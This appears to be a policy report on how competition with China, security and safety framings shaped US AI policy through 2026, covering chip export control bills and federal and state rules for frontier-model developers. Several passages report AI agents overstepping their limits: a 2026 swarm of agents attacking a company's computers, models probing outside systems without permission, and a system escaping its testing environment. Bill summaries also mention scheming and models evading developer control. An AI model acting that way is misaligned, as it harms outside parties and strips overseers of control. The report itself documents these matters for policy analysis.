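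These cases are fairly encouraging for advocates of testing, because government scientists continued to study dangerous capabilities after ministers stopped calling the subject "safety". Advocates of rules on bias have less reason to be pleased, since the British government said the institute would leave bias aside.

### Who promoted the race with China

Technology companies had been warning about China for years before the Action Plan. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, described how companies cited the race with China to argue against antitrust and privacy rules and for public funding of AI. A news photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which included the line that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google published a paper on the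 national security problems it saw in a set of antitrust bills. Twelve former security officials then signed a similar letter, and Politico found that all of them had ties to organizations linked to or funded by large technology companies.

The antitrust bills had little to do with AI safety, which shows that companies could use the argument about competition with China against whichever rule threatened them. The argument didn't always persuade officials. AI Now points out that Biden's 2021 order on competition rejected the idea that America should tolerate monopolies at home to resist foreign ones. Meanwhile, the Chinese government was also tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent.

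The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) argues that fears of "existential risks" from human-level AI have done as much as anything to speed up the industry, and AI Now doesn't regard the safety frame as a remedy. A company warned that its product may become extremely powerful can respond by asking for money to build it first.

Transformer's investigation focuses on who profited from warnings about competition with China. In 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched a huge project to build human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts in the same period. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner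 published a widely read essay in 2024 calling for a vast American build-out to beat China. He then launched a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and it grew to more than $1.5 billion.

Companies used the argument again in March 2025, in their comments to the White House on the coming Action Plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on the data companies use to train AI. Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, arguing that this would protect national security. Anthropic wanted the government to remove obstacles to adopting AI, but it also cited national security in asking for a federal capacity to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

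*Mutually Assured Deregulation* has a name for the main argument in these documents, the "Regulation Sacrifice". It is the view that an extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. The paper breaks this down into assumptions that a reader can check separately:

- A lead over China will last long enough to be useful.
- Rules slow companies down substantially.
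- Going faster without safeguards makes the country safer overall.

The paper rejects all of them. It answers the first with figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If a lead shrinks that quickly, a country gains little by giving up permanent rules to extend it. Supporters of the race could answer that a narrow lead makes each month of delay more harmful. This assumes that some event will soon reward whoever is ahead when it happens, such as the creation of the first AI that can rapidly improve itself. Someone who doesn't expect such an event has much less reason to give up the rules.

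#### The reply that they mean it

People who talk about the race may still be sincere. Transformer itself grants that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Biden officials had no shares to sell, but they became convinced the first country to build human-level AI could gain a lasting advantage, and restricted chip exports partly for that reason. Stephan Lang, a former US ambassador for communications policy, told Roll Call that leading in AI was essential to the national interest because the technology would transform the economy, national security and global influence. He also argued that exporting American AI could spread American values.

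Anthropic, which doesn't sell chips, wants tighter export controls, while Nvidia, which does, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both may be sincere, but sincerity is hard to judge when an argument also serves the interests of the company making it. Better evidence would come from people who stick to an argument that hurts their own interests, and the record contains few such cases.

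The motives of those paying for the advertisements in Washington also have no bearing on whether the argument is correct. Transformer's more serious objection is that the race story misdescribes China, whose main AI strategy doesn't mention human-level AI and focuses on spreading existing AI through the economy. Whether that objection is right depends on what China does.

### Opposite policies from the same phrase

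By 2026 both parties were talking about a "race" with China so often that the word had little fixed meaning. Roll Call collected examples from congressional hearings early that year. The table adds one from May 2025, which Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* describes.

| Speaker | What he wanted in order to win the race |
|---|---|
| Rep. Brett Guthrie, Republican | Power for the president to waive some environmental rules for mineral refineries |
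| Rep. Andy Barr, Republican | More coal production to supply data centres with electricity |
| Rep. Brian Mast, Republican | Security mechanisms that verify where exported chips are |
| Rep. Gregory Meeks, Democrat | Limits on selling the most advanced chips to China |
| David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser | Exports of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates |

Meeks wanted to win the race by withholding American chips from a rival, while Sacks wanted to win it by getting more of the world to depend on those chips. They could agree that the race was important and still oppose each other's policies. Representative Blake Moore, a Republican, complained in January 2026 that people "just keep saying it" and asked what the strategies were.

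An advocate who adds China to the case for an AI rule therefore gains less than the phrase's popularity suggests. None of the five policies would require an American developer to test a model. Roll Call and Foreign Affairs chose these examples, which are not a representative sample but do fit the prediction that the competition frame leads to measures on energy, construction and chips.

### The return of safety language in 2026

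Incidents involving AI models brought safety back into the debate. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all disclosed cases of their models breaking into or probing outside systems without permission, and OpenAI's models had reached US and Australian government websites. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how public concern moved within a month from cybersecurity to loss of human control. The incidents fitted both the security and safety frames, since break-ins are a familiar security problem but no foreign enemy was behind these.

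Amodei published an essay on September 12 calling for slower AI development. He feared that an AI swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Altman agreed and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Over the previous three and a half years, Altman had first urged Congress to regulate AI and later called prior approval disastrous.

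Trump replied two days later, posting that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He also boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Trump thus dismissed safety concerns and used competition with China as an argument against regulation, while taking credit for restraining an AI company.

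Basu (2026) observes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump had put AI warnings in the same category as climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia. This is a problem for advocates who hope to win over Republicans by changing their wording. Once a president has told his supporters that a danger is a partisan invention, they may hear a warning about rogue agents as partisan even when the speaker calls it a matter of national security. Sacks had already encouraged this view by describing a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

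A frame can be common without affecting policy. Talk of a race with China was widespread in the spring of 2025, and supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that America would lose without it, but Congress did not enact the ban. Safety was the main subject in September 2026, yet Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Policy can also influence language. R Street thinks Altman and other executives changed their tone in 2025 partly because the White House had already changed its policy. Politicians also do not always act as their words suggest. On September 29, fifteen days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed an accord on the safety of frontier models with the heads of six technology companies, who promised internal controls and independent auditors.

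## The record of chip export controls

Export controls on AI chips are the strongest evidence for the claim that a link to China gets AI measures through Congress, but none of the main chip bills had become law by December 4, 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a series of chip bills during 2026 with few votes against. For much of that time, the Trump administration was loosening controls that Congress wanted to tighten.

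### How the controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department decide which goods and technologies companies need a licence to export. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and reviews the applications. For AI chips, it sets technical thresholds, such as how much processing a chip can do. The restrictions also depend on the destination and the buyer. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that face tighter restrictions.

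A licence requirement can amount to a ban or allow some sales, depending on how the Commerce Department reviews applications. Under a "presumption of denial", it normally refuses them, while under "case-by-case review" it weighs each one on its merits. Commerce can switch from one policy to the other by publishing a rule, so a chip that was practically banned can go on sale without a vote in Congress.

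In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to send China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. It tightened the thresholds a year later, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fall just below them. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that the Trump administration announced a ban on H20 sales in April 2025, dropped it a few months later, and said in December that it would also allow sales of the far more powerful H200 and a similar chip from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival.

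### The bills of 2025 and 2026

Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China and other countries of concern. The Senate passed it in 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, the NDAA. Despite the argument about China, negotiators dropped it after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

The AI OVERWATCH Act followed in December 2025. Its sponsor, Representative Brian Mast, is a Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He said it would keep advanced chips "out of the hands of Chinese commie spies", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). The version that his committee approved treats two groups of chips differently:

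- Before licensing chips like the H200 for China, Russia or certain other countries, Commerce would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice. Congress could then pass a resolution to block the sale.
- Commerce would have to refuse licences for anything more powerful, including Nvidia's top chips, the Blackwell generation. The same would apply to any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 that reached the lower threshold, so Nvidia could not design another H20.

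Congress would probably block few sales under the notice procedure. Mast borrowed it from the law on arms sales, under which members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block sales since the 1970s. Khawam notes that none has ever stopped a sale, because Congress would have to override the president's veto. The refusal requirement is much stronger. Democrats on the committee backed the bill after an amendment added a two-year ban on sales, according to the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026).

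The Chip Security Act targets smuggling. Republican Tom Cotton leads it in the Senate. Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster lead it in the House, according to *Action Alert* (2026) from FDD Action, a group that lobbied for the bill as "national security legislation". The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips that can show whether someone has diverted them. The department could choose between methods such as remote location checks and periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the inspections could be announced in advance, so a smuggler could return the chips before inspectors arrive.

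A Chinese company that can't import a controlled chip can still rent one over the internet, in a data centre in another country. Representative Mike Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require a licence for this when it sees a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. "You can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either," Huizenga said in the floor debate (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

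*US senators target China tech loopholes* (IANS, 2026) describes a package of four smaller bills that Senators Jon Husted, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced in August 2026. One would require annual reports on China's AI capabilities, and another would extend the time limit for bringing export cases from five years to ten. A third would have BIS check whether American affiliates of blacklisted companies can get products that their parents can't, and the fourth would let BIS hire up to 25 outside specialists. Husted said China's strategy was "to steal and exploit", while Warner spoke of protecting America's technological edge, so the sponsors combined the security and competition frames.

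The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill led by Republican Senator Pete Ricketts, covers chipmaking machines. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records the votes on a House bill on the same subject and on two parts of the Husted–Warner package.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Votes | Position on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Banks (R) | Passed the Senate within the defence bill | Dropped in 2025 |
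| AI OVERWATCH Act | Mast (R); Banks (R) in the Senate | House committee 42–2, one voting present | Leaders have agreed to add it to the NDAA |
| Chip Security Act | Huizenga (R) and Foster (D); Cotton (R) in the Senate | House committee 42–0 | Leaders have agreed to add it to the NDAA |
| MATCH Act | Ricketts (R); Baumgartner (R) in the House | House committee 36–8 | Leaders have agreed to add it to the NDAA |
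| Remote Access Security Act | Lawler (R) | House committee 51–0; full House 369–22 | No Senate vote on the bill itself; the NDAA deal covers remote access |
| Husted–Warner package | Husted (R) and Warner (D) | House committee: reports on China 47–0, ten-year limit 44–0, specialists 42–2 | Introduced in the Senate in August |

Official records confirm most of these counts. The 42–2 count comes from Khawam and from Mollenkamp's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. The 42–0 count for the Chip Security Act comes from *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, although Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote that day. The committee counts are not broken down by party, but at most eight members opposed any of these bills, so most members of both parties must have supported each one.

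All 22 House votes against the Remote Access Security Act came from Republicans, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). That was a small revolt compared with the votes on two trade bills the same evening, which 43 and 45 Republicans opposed, as the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for LEGISLATIVE DAY OF JANUARY 12, 2026* (2026) shows.

These margins are a poor guide to whether a bill will become law. Representative Gabe Amo, a Democrat, reminded the House that it had passed the Remote Access Security Act once before. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, a page that tracks legislation, still lists it there. A member can vote for a popular bill in committee with little risk if he expects it to go no further.

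### What the administration did

While these bills moved through the House, the Commerce Department made it easier to sell chips to China. In January 2026 it replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and AMD's chip with case-by-case review. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that Chinese customers screened their users to keep the military out. The rule also limited shipments of each chip to half the number sold in the United States, and the Treasury would collect a 25 percent tariff. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, doubted that anyone could verify the certifications, because a buyer can move chips once they are inside China.

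By May 11, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Mast released in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tencent was to get 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000. The Pentagon now lists both companies as Chinese military companies. As of May, Nvidia and AMD had not delivered any of these chips, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. The approvals are therefore better evidence of what the administration was willing to allow than of what China received.

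Trump also approved tougher action that the Commerce Department did not carry out. In May, in August and on November 5, he approved measures against companies suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had not acted on them by the second week of November, Axios reported, citing six sources. AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026), a summary of that reporting, adds that the secretaries of defence, state and the Treasury all favoured the controls, while Lutnick warned that they "will start a trade war with China". The security argument had persuaded the president and most of the cabinet members involved, but Lutnick had to sign the rule and had not done so.

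A scandal at Nvidia then drew attention to the delay. On October 29 the New York Times reported that, according to US intelligence officials, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, already faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. Huang acknowledged an affair and resigned on November 12. He returned 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the board to take him back.

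On November 16, after the White House stepped in, Commerce issued an interim rule to close an indirect route by which Nvidia chips were reaching China. The rule came 11 days after Trump's third approval and less than three weeks after the scandal broke. The timing suggests the scandal helped prompt it, since the security arguments had been available all year.

Export controls that rest on Commerce Department rules are quick to adopt but easy to undo, so they can have low feasibility, as the H20 ban did. The record also complicates the prediction that security arguments do more to expand what a president can do than what Congress enacts. Congress had given the department broad discretion on national security grounds, and the Trump administration used it to permit sales that the Biden administration had restricted.

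### The chip provisions in the new defence bill

In July 2026, the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act were all due to be added to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, the NDAA (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Republicans agreed to include them in a manager's amendment, a package of changes offered by the senators in charge of a bill. But the Senate postponed the defence bill until after the elections (Roll Call, 2026, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*).

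The last holdout was Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. He approved the bills on December 3, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that he had not signalled support before. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add the bills to the final text, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The bills could still be dropped, as the GAIN AI Act was, but this time both chambers' leaders and the relevant committee chair support them.

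The security frame probably helped with the defence bill, where a measure on China seems to fit. But the sponsors still depended on the Banking Committee, whose chair could delay the deal until the last weeks of the Congress.

Some of the provisions have softened. The ban on Blackwell sales would last at least 18 months, down from two years in the House committee's amendment. Negotiators also relaxed the MATCH Act's limits on servicing chipmaking machines in China. An earlier version would have banned companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML from doing this work, but they would now need American permission instead. Rehman found that the Chip Security Act's deadlines are longer than in its May 2025 version, and guesses that industry pressure is the reason. But the package has gained a provision against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and its main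 duties would still be mandatory.

### Keeping chips from China, or selling them

Both sides in this dispute say they want America to beat China. Mast and most Democrats want to keep advanced chips from China. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, because refusing to sell them encourages China to build its own. He believed strict controls had helped Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei gain customers and had cost American companies revenue.

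Supporters and opponents of chip sales to China can both cite the same figures. Khawam reports that the January rule would allow China nearly 900,000 H200-class chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. If all of them arrived and Chinese production stayed the same, China's supply for the year would triple from about 450,000 to 1.35 million, and two-thirds of it would be American. Opponents can stress that supply would triple, while supporters can answer that Washington would have the power to cut off most of it.

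The value of the controls depends largely on how quickly China could make enough chips of its own. If it could do so within a year or two, the controls would lose American companies sales and gain little time. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, believes that China's inability to produce advanced chips in quantity is the main thing stopping it from overtaking the United States in AI. If he is right, selling China those chips removes the main obstacle. The argument for keeping China dependent on American chips is also weakened by the fact that delivered chips keep working after Washington stops sales. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H200 gives that argument some support.

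The security frame supports denying chips to China more clearly than the competition frame does. People worried about American chips in Chinese weapons have little reason to want more sales, whatever the revenue, while those who want America to win a contest can count revenue and market share as part of winning. Industry groups that represent major AI companies have used the competition argument against the Chip Security Act and related bills, saying the bills would hand AI supremacy to competitors. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, told congressional leaders that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology would do harm.

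Most members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee support restricting some exports and promoting others. On April 22, 2026, the committee voted 36–8 to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, 37–7 to promote exports of American AI systems, and 44–0 to process licence applications faster. These votes are compatible if the promoted exports go to friendly countries. The AI OVERWATCH Act itself would let trusted American cloud companies send chips to such countries with less paperwork. The committee could agree on these measures without deciding whether China should be allowed to buy a chip like the H200.

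### The frame or the subject

A bill on selling chips to China is about China however its sponsors present it, whereas the sponsor of a testing rule can choose whether to mention China. The votes on chip bills therefore can't show how much a China frame would add to support for a testing rule, because there is no version of the chip bills without China to compare them with.

The April committee meeting gives a rough indication of how much support talk of foreign rivals can win by itself. Members voted on 22 bills, most of them about export controls, and ten passed with no votes against. But the vote was only 25–19 for a bill that would let the secretaries of state, defence and energy propose export rules and would have the State Department evaluate how China combines civilian and military technology. A bill to keep American synthetic biology secrets from "foreign entities of concern" passed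 by 30–14. Nearly the same members voted on the same day, and the danger from foreign rivals was a theme in both the unanimous and the divided votes, so what each bill would do evidently mattered a great deal.

Democrats also had a partisan reason to support the controls. Biden had introduced them and Trump had loosened them, so defending them was a way to attack Trump. Amo supported Lawler's bill while accusing the president of "auctioning off our chips to the highest bidder". Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said in September that Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". The two parties voted together, but partisan conflict did not pause as the external-threat hypothesis predicts it would.

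Republican support is more impressive, because it went against their own president's policy. Sacks publicly agreed with a post calling the AI OVERWATCH Act an attack on presidential authority. A few days before the committee vote, around a dozen conservative influencers criticized the bill in very similar words, and two of their posts shared a typo. Mast accused Nvidia of paying them, though Nvidia has not confirmed any connection. Committee Republicans still supported the bill almost unanimously. Concern about China can evidently outweigh party loyalty, at least in a committee vote on a measure aimed at China.

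Chip controls also benefit from where their costs fall. They mainly hurt chipmakers and the manufacturers of chipmaking equipment, some of them foreign. Some AI developers gain from the controls, because they compete with Chinese companies that want American chips. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, compared selling chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". A testing requirement, by contrast, would put its costs on the developers. A criminal case also gave the Chip Security Act "new urgency", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A week before the bill came before the House committee, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the computer maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

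This evidence suggests that the subject explains most of the support. The frame may have helped the bills get into the NDAA, but lawmakers had tried to pass the GAIN AI Act through the NDAA a year earlier with much the same frame. The H200 decision, new smuggling cases, the elections and the Nvidia scandal came between the two attempts. Even Nvidia's resistance seems to have weakened. At a hearing on December 3, Banks told Huang that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill "and now you're saying you're for it".

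### Whether chip controls are AI rules

Chip controls affect who can build powerful AI, and some safety advocates support them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also campaigns for safety testing, endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act. Advocates may hope that a larger American lead would give American developers time to be careful. But the bills do not require developers to use the time that way, and a developer could use it to train a more dangerous model.

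These bills would impose a different kind of rule from the ones advocates want for frontier models. Exporters, cloud companies and equipment makers would have to apply for licences, track chips and screen foreign customers, but a developer in San Francisco could still release a model without testing it or publishing a safety plan. On the same day in April, the House committee voted 43–0 for a bill to stop foreign adversaries from extracting the technical features of American models. That bill also treats American developers as needing protection.

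Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, raised a safety concern in the debate on remote access. He said that rivals (Russia, Iran, North Korea and China) should not use American chips to train "systems that evade human oversight", and nobody objected. Under the bill, an American company could train such a system on the same chips without a licence. The text that the House passed does not mention human oversight, and it leaves the commerce secretary to decide which uses are dangerous.

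Some provisions could be useful for later rules on developers. If BIS hired specialists in advanced chips and models, Commerce would be better able to run the kind of oversight Representative Lori Trahan wants to give it. Location tracking could help inspectors verify an international agreement on AI, although the Chip Security Act covers only exported chips, not those in American data centres. When export controls constrained an American developer, Anthropic, in June 2026, the administration used powers it already had.

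## The record of rules for AI developers in the United States

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law binding the developers of frontier models, although sponsors had presented such bills as matters of security, competition, safety and ethics. California, New York and Illinois had passed such laws. Supporters presented them mainly as safety measures, and in all three states Democrats held the governorship and both chambers of the legislature.

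| Rule | Frame | Main duty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (December 2024) | Security, under a competition title | Government review of frontier models before release | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill (September 2025) | Safety, security and ethics together | Take part in federal testing before release | Not law |
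| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Safety, with a promise to stay competitive | Safety plans, audits and incident reports | Not law; Trahan is revising it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Safety | Keep the ability to shut a model down | Not law |
| American AI Security Act (September 2026) | Security | Mandatory requirements for developers | Not law |
| AI Safety Board bill | Safety | Oversight by a board | Republican senators blocked it in September 2026 |
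| California's SB 53 | Safety, including security threats | Safety plans and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety | Safety plans and incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Safety | Annual independent audits | Takes effect in January 2027; audits start in 2028 |

The frames come from the bills themselves and from what their sponsors and supporters said, except for the American AI Security Act and the AI Safety Board bill, whose frames come only from their names.

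### Frames and duties in the federal bills

A 2024 bill titled the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Its sponsors were two Republican senators, Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, two Democrats, Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and an independent, Angus King. The office would have had 90 days to check a frontier model's safeguards. *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan “Preserving American Dominance in AI Act”* (Office of Sen. Angus King, 2024) compares this review to the government's screening of foreign investments for security risks. The bill presumed approval, so the office would have needed a reason to stop a release.

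The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) is framed around national security. According to its findings, terrorists or hostile states could use advanced AI to cause widespread harm. Under another clause, American industry should keep an advantage over foreign adversaries. The president of the campaign group ARI described the bill differently, praising it in ARI's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* as the first comprehensive bill on AI's existential risks.

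The national security framing may have narrowed Romney's bill. The office it proposed would have overseen chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It would also have studied unforeseen risks, but a model that escaped its developer's control without contributing to any of the five listed risks would have fallen outside the office's main job. Romney introduced the bill two weeks before the Congress ended, too late to show whether the framing could win votes.

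Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), uses almost every frame. Its opening statement lists risks to national security, public safety, economic competitiveness, civil liberties and labour markets. The incidents the bill covers range from a foreign adversary turning AI into a weapon to "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its operators.

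Anyone who released a frontier model without taking part in the Energy Department's testing programme would be fined at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to give the department what it asked for, such as code and training data, but could then release the model regardless of the test results. The department would use the results to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days.

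When the senators introduced the bill, the White House was warning that regulation could harm competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day, and its sponsors were still asking for a vote a year later.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with two more members from each party. Under the bill, a developer's duties grow with its size, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

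- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on its abilities and risks when releasing it, and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also have to publish a safety plan, follow it and undergo an annual independent audit.
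- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need a licensed outside organization to assess its safeguards continuously.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by helping someone build a weapon, committing a serious crime without human oversight, or evading its developer's control. If such a risk were imminent, the commerce secretary could suspend the model. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding, and the developer could challenge it in court.

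None of the six sponsors mentioned China or national security in the statements collected in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). They justified the rules by pointing to the danger of the models. Obernolte did say the bill would keep America "the global leader in AI", and Trahan promised not to slow "the innovation that keeps America competitive". These remarks about competition were meant to reassure people who feared that rules would make the country lose its lead.

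The two parties' statements were similar. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire". Erin Houchin, a Republican, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and said America needed both innovation and guardrails to stay ahead of its adversaries.

#### The "kill switch" bill

On the same day, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

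In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the two representatives made safety arguments. Lieu warned of AI systems that "go rogue", and Moran said people must remain able to control the technology they build. The security arguments came mostly from advocacy groups. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute called the power to deactivate dangerous systems "a national security necessity" if America was to keep its lead. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that, because "brakes are the reason cars go fast", developers who could shut down their agents would win more customers.

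The politicians were therefore more willing to talk about loss of control than some advocates might have expected. One Texas Republican's views aren't enough to show what his colleagues think, but Houchin's statement about the escaped model is further evidence of this willingness. Advocates who assume that Republicans will only listen to warnings about foreign enemies may be relying on outdated advice from 2024.

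#### The Senate in September 2026

Senators gave rules for AI developers more serious attention after the summer's break-ins by AI agents. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), Trump's June order had ruled out mandatory licensing, but the American AI Security Act, introduced on September 18, would impose mandatory requirements. Republican senators blocked an attempt that month to fast-track the AI Safety Board bill. A single objection is normally enough to stop such an attempt, so the block doesn't show how the full Senate would have voted.

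The most important talks took place between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

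Cruz, who had spent years warning that regulation would help China, described the draft as dealing with biological and nuclear threats. This security frame may have made it easier for him to consider a binding duty. The negotiators agreed that the threat was serious but still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks and opposed overriding state laws in exchange for a weak federal standard.

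As of September 28, Congress could plausibly pass only one AI measure before the elections, a "relatively toothless" bill on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

#### Committees and an AI law that passed

The bills only partly support the prediction that a security frame sends a rule to security committees and agencies. The dominance bill included findings about weapons, but it went to the Senate Commerce Committee and would have put the new office in the Commerce Department. The kill switch bill would give its main power to the Department of Homeland Security, although its two sponsors talked mostly about safety. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill mixes frames and relies on classified testing. Sponsors evidently have much freedom to combine a frame with the agency and tools they prefer.

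Congress has also passed at least one AI-related law without any appeal to China. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, targets intimate images published without a person's consent, including images made with AI. It binds people who post the images and platforms that host them, so it has little bearing on testing frontier models. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows a selection of bills, listed it as the only one enacted by early August 2026.

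### How the state laws passed

The state laws have much in common with the FRONTIER Act. California requires developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York will require safety plans from developers with annual revenue above $500 million and incident reports within 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. Illinois is the first in the country to require annual independent audits of frontier developers.

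In its findings for SB 53, California warned of catastrophic risks from both malicious use and malfunction, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The law thus treats some security threats as part of AI safety. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, he stressed that the state could protect its communities while its AI industry continued to thrive. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York presented the RAISE Act as a strong standard for frontier AI safety while the federal government was falling behind. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the privacy and technology think tank FPF, likewise describes the Illinois measure as a frontier model safety bill.

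Bills defended on safety grounds could therefore become law, at least in Democratic states, but safety arguments did not guarantee it. California provides the most useful comparison, because Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year before he signed SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, Democrats controlled the legislature both times, and both bills were presented as protection against catastrophic risks.

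The main change was that SB 53 dropped SB 1047's testing requirement and relies mostly on making developers disclose their plans and report incidents. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had also asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended more transparency. So the weaker bill became law without a switch to arguments about national security or China. This is only one pair of bills, and other things changed between 2024 and 2025.

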